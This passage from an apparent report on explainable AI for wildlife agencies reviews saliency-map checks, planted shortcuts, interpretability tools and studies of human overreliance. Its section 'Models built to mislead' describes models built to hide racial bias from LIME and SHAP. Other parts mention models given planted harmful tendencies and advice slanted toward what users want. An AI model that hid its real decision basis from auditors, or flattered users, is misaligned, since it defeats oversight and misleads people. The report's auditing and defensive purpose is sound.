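The last check matters because a model that leans towards the answer its user wants could support that answer with accurate but selective citations. Staff can do all three checks without access to the model. Finding out how a fluent rationale affects their judgement requires separate experiments with people.

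### How far the methods reach in late 2026

No study described here reports how much of a model's behaviour these tools explain. The closest figure is from Lindsey and colleagues, who got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Autoencoders also leave part of the activity unexplained. The one Beattie and colleagues used on fish images missed about 18 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the missing part may affect the output.

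The tools also require access that agencies often lack. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't see its activations, so only the developer can trace its circuits. For open models, researchers have published much of the necessary code, but interpreting the results takes training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves".

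The main reason for optimism is Anthropic's proposed tool for describing a language model's activations in ordinary sentences, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). In tests on a model that researchers had deliberately given harmful tendencies, AI agents with the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The team has released versions for popular open models. However, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and need independent confirmation.

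Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), including three members of that team, reported the least favourable result in *Would this change your answer?*. They tested whether sentence descriptions, sparse autoencoders and a third tool help an AI agent to predict a model's behaviour. The agent read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

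The two results are compatible. The successful tests looked for tendencies that researchers had planted through narrow training, while Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that arose naturally. Their tools could also only read activations, not change them, so the result isn't evidence against interventions like those on the blue jay or Dallas. But an agency's question about a recommendation is usually closer to the one Karvonen and colleagues studied, because the agency wants to know which part of its request produced the advice.

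An agency using a species classifier built on an open vision model could reasonably commission a university group to look for features that respond to the background and suppress them. For a language model, the agency would learn more by editing the prompt. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they changed two misleading names in the code, the model misread it in one of 30. A full investigation with several such edits cost about one or two dollars.

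Staff at an agency could test a model's advice on baiting by running a request 30 times as written and 30 times without the sentence that mentions the director's view, then counting how often the model recommends baiting. A fall from 26 to 1 would show that the sentence strongly influenced the advice. A fall from 18 to 14 could easily be chance, so staff would need more runs before drawing a conclusion. They would also have to suspect that sentence beforehand, because the test can't reveal the influence of text that nobody tries removing.

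## Checking that an explanation matches the model

An explanation can look right because it agrees with what the reader already knows about the animal, even if the model worked in some other way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. The edge detector used neither the model nor its training data, yet its output looked much like some of the heatmaps. An ecologist who saw a neat outline of a seal in either would probably approve of it. Bent and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to an expert, and faithful if it reflects the information the model used. Checking faithfulness requires tests on the model, because an expert can judge only plausibility by eye.

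When a heatmap misleads someone about a seal detector, any of three things may have gone wrong:

| Failure | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is wrong about the model | The heatmap marks the seal, but the detector responded to the ice around it | Change the seal and the ice separately, and run the detector again |
| The model is wrong about nature | The heatmap correctly marks a patch of black ice that the detector took for a seal | Compare detections with expert labels, including at new sites |
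| The reader misreads a correct explanation | The heatmap marks the ice, and the reader concludes that its colour misled the detector | Ask the reader to predict what the detector will do if the ice changes colour, then try it |

To fix these problems, an agency would need another explanation method in the first case, better training data in the second, and a clearer report in the third.

### Remove what the explanation marks as important

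An auditor can start by altering the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and running the model again. If the output barely changes, the explanation is probably wrong. It may still be right if other inputs can produce the same output. For example, a model might advise baiting if either cameras or footprints show foxes. When both do, removing the camera records alone changes nothing, so the auditor should also remove related inputs together. For images, the auditor should compare the result with altering equally large areas that the heatmap left unmarked, because any damage to a picture may lower a detector's confidence.

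The harbour seal study *On Thin Ice* is the most detailed attempt in conservation to check that an explanation matches the model. Zhou and colleagues had 1,974 drone images with boxes drawn around the seals, and kept 76 for testing. Besides producing heatmaps, they divided each test image into small patches and altered patches in or next to a seal's box. At each step, a program chose the patch that lowered the detector's confidence most, stopping when the detector missed the seal or the program reached its limit.

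| Change to the patches | Average fall in confidence (scale 0 to 1) | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fill | 0.97 | 97% |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 80% |
| Blur | 0.27 | 21% |

The results show that the detector needed something at the seal's location, but they do not establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that it relied on the outline of the body and not on its surroundings. The edits left the wider background unchanged, so a detector that required both a seal shape and floating ice would have produced the same results.

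The test also reveals little about the heatmaps, because the program chose patches by their effect on the detector, not by their heatmap scores. Zhou and colleagues also adapted LIME to give more weight to patches near a detection and suppress distant ones, which must account for some of LIME's success in placing its most important pixel inside a seal's box. They report that every detection disappeared in an extra test with black patches, but this covers only 40 of the 76 images, and they don't explain what happened in the other 36.

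Plain or noisy patches are also unlike anything in a real photograph, so the detector may have reacted partly to the patches themselves, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A companion study, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used an image generator to make realistic edits. It used a different detector, trained on drone images from the same park, and the 44 test images in which that detector had found a seal with at least 0.40 confidence.

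- When they painted ice or water over the seals, the detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 images.
- When they tried to replace the seals with boats, the generator drew a convincing boat in 20 images, and the detector reported ten of those boats as seals.
- When they pasted the seals onto 15 new backgrounds, the detector lost them in only 42 of 660 images. Beaches caused the most trouble, with losses in 14 of 44.

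The new backgrounds are much better evidence that the seal matters more than its surroundings, though only for this second detector. The experiment also started with seals that the detector had already found, so it can't show whether the background explains the ones it missed. Realistic edits take more computing time than black patches, but the time is manageable. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a rate of 50,000 generated images in five days on one high-end processor. At that rate, 660 images would take about an hour and a half.

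### How the black ice came to light

Zhou and colleagues found the detector's mistakes by comparing its detections with the human labels. The false detections included several patches of black ice, four dark shapes at the edges of images and one in open water. Another detection counted as a mistake was a real seal that the annotators had missed. The team then examined the heatmaps, which marked the black ice and helped to trace the source of the error. Without the labels, a heatmap centred on a dark, curved shape might have reassured a reviewer that the detection was correct.

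The team also warns that the detector may confuse seals with rocks, although its list of errors doesn't name rocks. The companion study found a related weakness in the second detector, which lost seals in eight of 44 images with rocky backgrounds. The training data may have contributed to the confusion with ice, because the team had discarded photographs without a seal on floating ice, which limited the examples of ice without seals.

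Researchers have interpreted the same heatmaps in two ways. Zhou and colleagues attribute the black-ice mistake to low-level visual similarity rather than biological features. Bent and colleagues, an overlapping team, point to the patch's curve, which resembles a seal's body. Testing the model on images edited to lighten the ice but keep its outline, and then on images edited to change the outline but keep the colour, would help settle the question. The answer affects whether to photograph dark ice of any shape or pale ice with seal-like curves for the training data.

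### Randomise the model

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their heatmaps depended on what the detector had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had introduced two tests for this in 2018. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

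Heatmaps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same when the weights were random, so they could not have explained what the network had learned. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative scores no longer correlated with the original ones after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the outline of a bird remained visible, so an auditor who only looked at the pictures could have missed the change.

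Later researchers found that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the correct object and passed this version of the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to detectors, the kind of model used in the seal studies. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes refinements that make the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of each image.

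The seal detector's heatmaps come from methods related to Grad-CAM, but that doesn't guarantee they would pass the test, since Guided Grad-CAM is also related and failed. Passing is only modest evidence that an explanation matches the model, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass too. The test also requires access to the weights, so the customer of a closed system would have to ask the supplier to run it.

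### Plant a known shortcut

For most models, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers can get around this by training a model to use a shortcut they have chosen. As Sarpong and Commey point out, this gives them a known answer about the model, which human opinions about the evidence can't supply. To test a heatmap method for camera traps, an auditor could:

1. add a small mark to every leopard photograph in a copy of the training data;
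2. train a new classifier on that copy;
3. add the mark to photographs of other animals, and confirm that the classifier now reports leopards;
4. check whether the heatmaps point to the mark;
5. make heatmaps of the same marked photographs with a classifier that ignores the mark, and check that they don't point to it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran tests like this on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. As the shortcut, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it switched more than 85 per cent of other images to the chosen class, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent. They then measured how closely heatmaps from four methods matched an ideal one that marked only the shortcut.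 On their scale, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity and scores above 0.75 high similarity. The ranges below cover the four methods, applied to images with the tag.

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

In the dog photographs, heatmaps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the model did not use it (second column) as when it did (first column). An auditor who ran only the fourth step would therefore have approved a method that raises false alarms. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A camera trap with a slightly unfocused lens could create a similar shortcut if it photographed most of the leopards.

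The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and nobody had warned the participants, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those given a method that tests for a named concept, such as stripes, clearly rejected the classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. This suggests using explanations to check specific suspicions, and staff who know the cameras may be able to say what to check for.

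*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure and concluded, more hopefully, that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. More recent methods still need the test, however. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with increasing amounts of a planted shortcut, so that they relied less and less on real features of the images. The scores for those features should have fallen too. Bent and colleagues suggest post hoc concept bottleneck models for ecology, but when one version was tested on a set of face photographs, the scores rose as accuracy on clean images fell (a correlation of −0.84). On a second set of images, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

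Planting a shortcut tests the explanation method on a specially trained model. The agency's own model may rely on something else, so the auditor still has to test that model directly.

### Repeat with other methods and settings

An auditor should first run the same method again with a different random seed, then with other reasonable settings, such as a different reference site for SHAP or a different division of the image for LIME. If the inputs ranked as most important change, the agency shouldn't base a decision on the ranking. The auditor should try other methods last, because methods that measure different things can give different results without either being wrong.

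Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Based on the interviews, the team measured agreement on the highest-ranked inputs, their order and their signs. Suppose one method ranks foxes, rainfall and fire highest at a site, in that order, and another ranks foxes, fire and roads highest. They share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only foxes have the same position in both rankings, so rank agreement is 1/3.

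The team compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

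Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A removal test would have given them a better basis for choosing, because it checks each explanation against the model.

Agreement between explanation methods is easier to over-interpret. Zhou and colleagues suggest that confidence should grow when different methods highlight the same features, which is reasonable if the methods could fail independently. But their two kinds of heatmap combine the same type of internal information from the detector, and their version of LIME favours areas near a detection. All three could therefore highlight a seal for reasons unrelated to what the detection depended on. *Reckoning with the Disagreement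 Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more. A supplier who does this should still have to show that the shared explanation passes the removal test.

### Models built to mislead

The tests so far assume that the supplier is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that hid their reliance on race or gender from both methods. One was based on a rule that labelled defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk purely because they were African-American. The version designed to deceive LIME made the same decisions as the original rule, but LIME ranked an irrelevant input first for every defendant in the test set. The version designed to deceive SHAP succeeded for 84 per cent of defendants and matched the original decisions for 91 per cent.

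Running the explanation software independently would not have protected an auditor, because the deception was in the model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an easier precaution is to look at the model's decisions on real records, since LIME and SHAP both work with altered ones. A table of actual decisions by race would have exposed the COMPAS rule immediately.

A conservation agency could do the same if it suspected that a model used land ownership to decide where to recommend restrictions. It would tabulate the recommendations for real sites by owner, then compare sites that have different owners but similar habitat and species records. If the recommendations for these sites still differed by owner, that would justify demanding the model's code and training data.

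### What no importance score can guarantee

Ranking a model's inputs by importance has limits even when the supplier is honest and the software calculates every number correctly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that two equally accurate models predict where marsupials live, one relying more on temperature and the other more on elevation. A stable ranking is the same for both models and a complete ranking has no ties, so a ranking that is both must be wrong about one of the models. An agency can avoid the contradiction by giving up completeness and reporting temperature and elevation as tied.

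Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a different limit for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Consider two models that predict nest failure from the number of foxes alone:

| Foxes | Prediction, model A | Prediction, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

For a site with 50 foxes and a reference site with none, both methods give foxes a value of 0.30 in either model, because the values must add up to the difference between the two sites' predictions, 0.50 and 0.20. But removing ten foxes lowers the prediction in model A and raises it in model B. A manager who took the positive value to mean that fewer foxes would lower the prediction would be right only about model A.

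The theorem extends this to any question about how a model behaves near a particular case. If the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as with most neural networks, then a test based only on these values satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of correctly identifying a model that has the behaviour, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of correctly identifying one that doesn't. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 can guarantee a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than ignoring the model and reporting the behaviour at random 90% of the time.

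These guarantees concern the worst case, and the theorem doesn't cover simple classes such as linear models. The methods might do better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did on images.

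*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness when it compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (about 0.26 and 0.28 in two settings) and had no reliable relationship with their direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it many times with different values of the input in question. Twenty runs with fox counts between 40 and 60 would easily distinguish model A from model B. When inputs interact, the number of runs needed grows quickly: trying every combination of 20 values for each of five inputs takes 3.2 million runs. An auditor of a baiting model should therefore start with the combinations that managers expect to face, such as fewer foxes in a dry year.

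## Testing whether explanations help people judge the advice

An explanation can describe perfectly how a model works and still lead a manager to accept bad advice. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing the decisions people make when they get AI advice alone and when they also get an explanation. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

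Suppose an AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. One group of people sees only the advice, and an equally skilled group also sees explanations.

| Outcome | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 64 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 3 |
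| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 77 |

When a question has a yes-or-no answer, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Out of 100 decisions, the group without explanations therefore gets 74 right, by following 64 correct recommendations and rejecting 10 wrong ones. The group with explanations gets 77 right, by following 74 correct recommendations and rejecting 3 wrong ones. Explanations raise accuracy by three percentage points. They would probably also raise trust, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, because people follow 91 recommendations with explanations and 74 without. But people with explanations catch only 3 of the system's 20 mistakes, compared with 10 for people without them.

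Overreliance means following wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it takes two numbers. In this example, the share of correct advice that people follow rises from 80 to 92.5 per cent, but the share of wrong advice they reject falls from 50 to 15 per cent.

Explanations raised accuracy only because people followed more advice. Someone who followed 74 recommendations at random would make 64.4 correct decisions on average, so people without explanations gained 9.6 correct decisions by choosing which advice to follow. Someone who followed 91 at random would make 74.6, so people with explanations gained only 2.4 by choosing. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have given 80 correct decisions.

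The explanations could do more harm than good despite the three extra correct decisions. If every recommendation were to stop surveying a site, rejecting right advice would waste a survey, and following wrong advice would abandon a surviving population. The explanations would then prevent ten wasted surveys but lead people to abandon seven surviving populations.

### Average effects on accuracy and trust

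*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in which people chose between fixed answers. It compared their accuracy in standard deviations, which account for how widely scores vary. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, and most of that gain came from the advice. Compared with advice alone, explanations added 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would move an average participant to about the 54th percentile.

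Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance by checking whether its authors had explained how they assigned people to groups. The gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature importance added 0.11 and similar examples added 0.07, while the estimate for counterfactuals was −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals was −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately harmful or moderately helpful. An agency has a sound reason to ask for counterfactuals if its staff can check them against the model, but there is no good evidence that they will improve decisions.

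Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so people could be catching fewer mistakes despite a gain of 0.09, as in the example above. It also leaves out experiments in which people saw explanations only after deciding, so it can't show how well explanations teach people to do a task themselves.

The average effect on trust is also modest. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The correlation is weak on the scale they use in their results, though they call it moderate in their abstract. They also report two very different test statistics for what seems to be the same analysis, so the correlation is best treated as approximate.

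A stronger correlation would not necessarily be good news, because an explanation that exposes a bad model should reduce trust in it.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results, from two experiments with professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where a defect might be. In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. They too saw either a score alone or a score with a heatmap.

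| Outcome | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a problem and the accuracy on images without one. In both experiments, the average person with a heatmap scored slightly higher on this measure than the AI alone, which scored 95.6 per cent in the factory and 82.2 per cent in radiology. Workers took about five seconds per image and radiologists about ten, with or without heatmaps.

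The factory workers improved on every measure. The radiologists' results look more like the invented example, because their accuracy rose while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 57.7 to 50.8 per cent. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this fall. They conclude that explanations made experts more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but only the factory figures support this.

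The last row of the table also rests on very few AI mistakes. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment, with three false alarms and two missed defects or lesions. Many people judged those images, but the results can't show how well heatmaps help with other kinds of mistake.

The factory heatmap probably worked because it marked a small part of the board, which the worker could quickly compare with the picture of a faultless one. Expertise seems to have mattered less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The radiologists had no healthy X-ray of the same patient for comparison, so knowing where to look helped them less.

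### Written reasons

Fluent written reasons can make a language model's advice easier to accept, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Three-quarters of the participants also saw a rationale that the model wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

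None of the rationales detectably changed accuracy. People who read the neutral ones followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. In an unplanned analysis, this extra reliance was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive rationales didn't increase reliance further, but people took longer to decide after reading them.

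An experiment with used cars found that explanations helped slightly. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right for 75 per cent of the cars, and half the participants also saw its reasons. Mishra and colleagues report that explanations increased "appropriate reliance", but they use this term for the share of correct decisions, which is just accuracy. That share was about 65 per cent for participants who saw explanations and 62 per cent for those who didn't.

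The gain came from right advice, which people followed 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They rejected 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So explanations made people more willing to accept advice, but there was no sign that they helped people spot mistakes. Even the best group made only 66.9 per cent of its decisions correctly, and would have done better by accepting all the advice.

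The experiment also showed some participants the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications, along with its overall advice. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them didn't change people's decisions. Overall, people who saw this display, which an agency might think harmless, rejected 35.8 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9 per cent for everyone else.

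A wildlife system that displays "camera and microphone both indicate a fox" could have the same effect. Before showing such a message, the agency should use past records to check whether the system is right more often when the two sources agree.

### Bird identification

The tests closest to conservation involve birds. Bogani and colleagues had 342 members of the public identify ten sparrows each, with or without the concept bottleneck model, which predicts the species from six named features. The model misidentified two of each person's ten birds.

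| Help given | Correct overall | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Model's answer | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and features | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and features that users can change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the other columns and could be off by about five points. They suggest that people without help did best on the birds the model got wrong, but those differences were not statistically significant.

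Both groups that saw the features were significantly more accurate overall than people without help, but neither was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer.

The option to change features looked promising for those who used it. They changed features mostly where the model had made a mistake, and their accuracy was 88 per cent on birds where they changed at least one feature, compared with 79 per cent on the other birds. But 30 of the 86 people with this option never changed anything. Leaving them out raises the group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly better than that of people who saw only the answer. However, people who chose to change features may have been more careful to begin with. An agency can't leave out the staff who ignore an explanation, so it should go by the figure for the whole group.

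A companion experiment on fraudulent emails, with 363 people, showed a clearer gain in catching the model's mistakes. The model's features included signs of time pressure and requests for a reply. When the model was wrong, people who could see these features but not change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only its answer.

The bird experiment also shows how a trust questionnaire can mislead. People who had changed features were more accurate than people who saw only the answer, and they had also seen more of the model's mistakes. They gave lower ratings when asked whether the system could outperform a novice.

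Bogani and colleagues used only photographs in which all six features were clearly visible. A camera trap may catch half an animal in the dark, and a list of features is less useful when the photograph doesn't show them.

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Many wanted to know how confident the app was. One wanted it to mark the part of a recording that led to each identification, because it is hard to match sounds to species when several birds are singing at once. Both features would help people check the app's answers.

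The researchers then showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, for one correct identification and two wrong ones. Fourteen people preferred explanations that matched parts of their photograph to parts of typical photographs of the species. Many found the heatmaps too coarse, and a common complaint was that they were "just highlighting the bird". One person worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would harm people trying to learn. Kim and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people tended to believe AI outputs that came with explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that imperfect explanations can mislead.

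These interviews are a good source of ideas for what to test. But as the study of a simulated self-driving car showed, the explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps them most.

Rankings by experts have the same weakness. In Finzel, Hilme and colleagues' *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (2024), four people with experience in ornithology, birding or bird photography ranked heatmaps, written rules, a combination of the two, and official species descriptions. They preferred the combination and the official descriptions. But the official descriptions contain nothing about the classifier, so the experts were probably judging how well each item helped them tell the birds apart. They also agreed with each other much less about blackbirds (0.18) than about sparrows (0.70), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

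### From naming a bird to baiting foxes

These results apply most directly to staff who review detections. Like the people in the experiments, they judge many similar images, each with a right answer that they can often see for themselves. A box around a half-hidden animal in a camera-trap picture serves much the same purpose as the factory heatmap.

Advice to bait foxes has no such visible answer. Two managers who agree on every fact may still disagree about it because they value the marsupials differently. None of the experiments above tested managers choosing a conservation action. Haag's analysis also excludes tasks where people rank options or estimate quantities, so it doesn't cover choosing sites for a reserve or setting a quota.

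A manager also has more time than the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, who spent about ten seconds on each X-ray. A manager may spend a week on one decision and discuss it with colleagues. The manager could use the extra time to find a fault in the explanation, or to build a case for advice they already like.

Some parts of a management decision, however, have right answers. The manager can check whether the system used the correct fire date, whether a camera had moved, and whether the advice would change if the fox count were lower. Experiments on catching mistakes are more relevant to these questions than to the choice between baiting and a survey.

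### When explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation is most likely to help when people can easily check it. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that being able to verify a claim independently predicts how people rely on AI better than having an explanation does. Suppose the fox system lists the data behind its advice, including "last fire: 2011". A manager who fought a fire on the reserve last year will see the error at once. If the system instead gives a Shapley value of 0.30 for foxes, the manager has nothing to check it against.

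Explanations can also help by showing that the model's reasoning differs from the user's. If the explanation shows that the sparrow model detected no stripes on a bird that plainly has them, the user has a specific reason to doubt its answer. This helps only people who can judge the feature themselves, and even they may reject a correct identification because they notice that the model missed the stripes. A wrong answer may also come with reasons that the user finds entirely sensible.

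People may also need practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. People given explanations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two if they never learned the correct answers, and 0.30 better if they did, although the interval for the second estimate ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

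Feedback might explain the difference, but Berger and colleagues found no study that had deliberately given it to some people and not to others. Only 24 of the results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from people who had explanations but no feedback. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and the rationales still didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because 20 cases were too few to learn from.

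Staff who review bat calls or camera-trap images could get feedback within days if an expert checks a sample of their decisions. Managers who bait foxes can't get feedback that quickly, but the agency could let them practise on simulated reserves, where a computer can show what each action would have achieved. They would learn how the system makes mistakes in the simulation, but it may make other mistakes on a real reserve.

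### Warnings and independent first decisions

A warning about errors takes less work to produce than an explanation and may do more to reduce overreliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of cells. A simulated AI gave them advice that was systematically wrong for some samples. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some people read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to reduce people's tendency to follow wrong advice.

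It also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked without it. A general warning about errors and bias also made this less likely. But warnings did not remove the harm. In the third experiment, people with AI support still made more errors than people who did the task alone. The rule for classifying the cells was simple, and earlier participants had applied it well without help, so the AI had little to offer. An agency should likewise be wary of giving experienced staff advice on identifications they rarely get wrong.

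A wildlife alert could include a line such as "20 of the last 100 alerts at sites like this were wrong". The agency would still need to check that staff don't respond to it by ignoring genuine alerts.

Staff could also record their own decision before they see the advice, a form of cognitive forcing that makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but took more effort. That effort would be hard to justify for 100,000 camera-trap images but trivial for a baiting decision that a manager makes once a year. The record also lets the agency count how often the advice turned a good decision into a bad one, where someone later establishes the right answer.

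### Running a trial

An agency can test explanations on its own staff before it pays for them. For the fox system, a trial with 40 managers and field staff might work like this:

1. Prepare 40 fictional autumns with a simulation of the reserve, so that the better action in each is known. Choose 30 in which the system's advice is right and ten in which it is wrong because of a planted fault, such as a mistyped fire date or a camera that someone has moved.
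2. Give everyone the same case files, with enough information to expose each fault.
3. Choose 20 people at random to see the advice alone, and give the other 20 the advice with explanations.
4. Ask everyone to choose between baiting and a survey in each case, and record how long they take.
5. For each person, count how many of the 30 right recommendations they followed and how many of the ten wrong ones they rejected.

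The agency should decide beforehand what result would justify buying the explanations. It might require people to catch at least two more of the ten faults on average, while still following at least 27 of the 30 right recommendations. It should also count each person in their assigned group, including those who never opened an explanation.

It is important to report the two counts separately because the effect on accuracy depends on how often the system is right:

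accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × r

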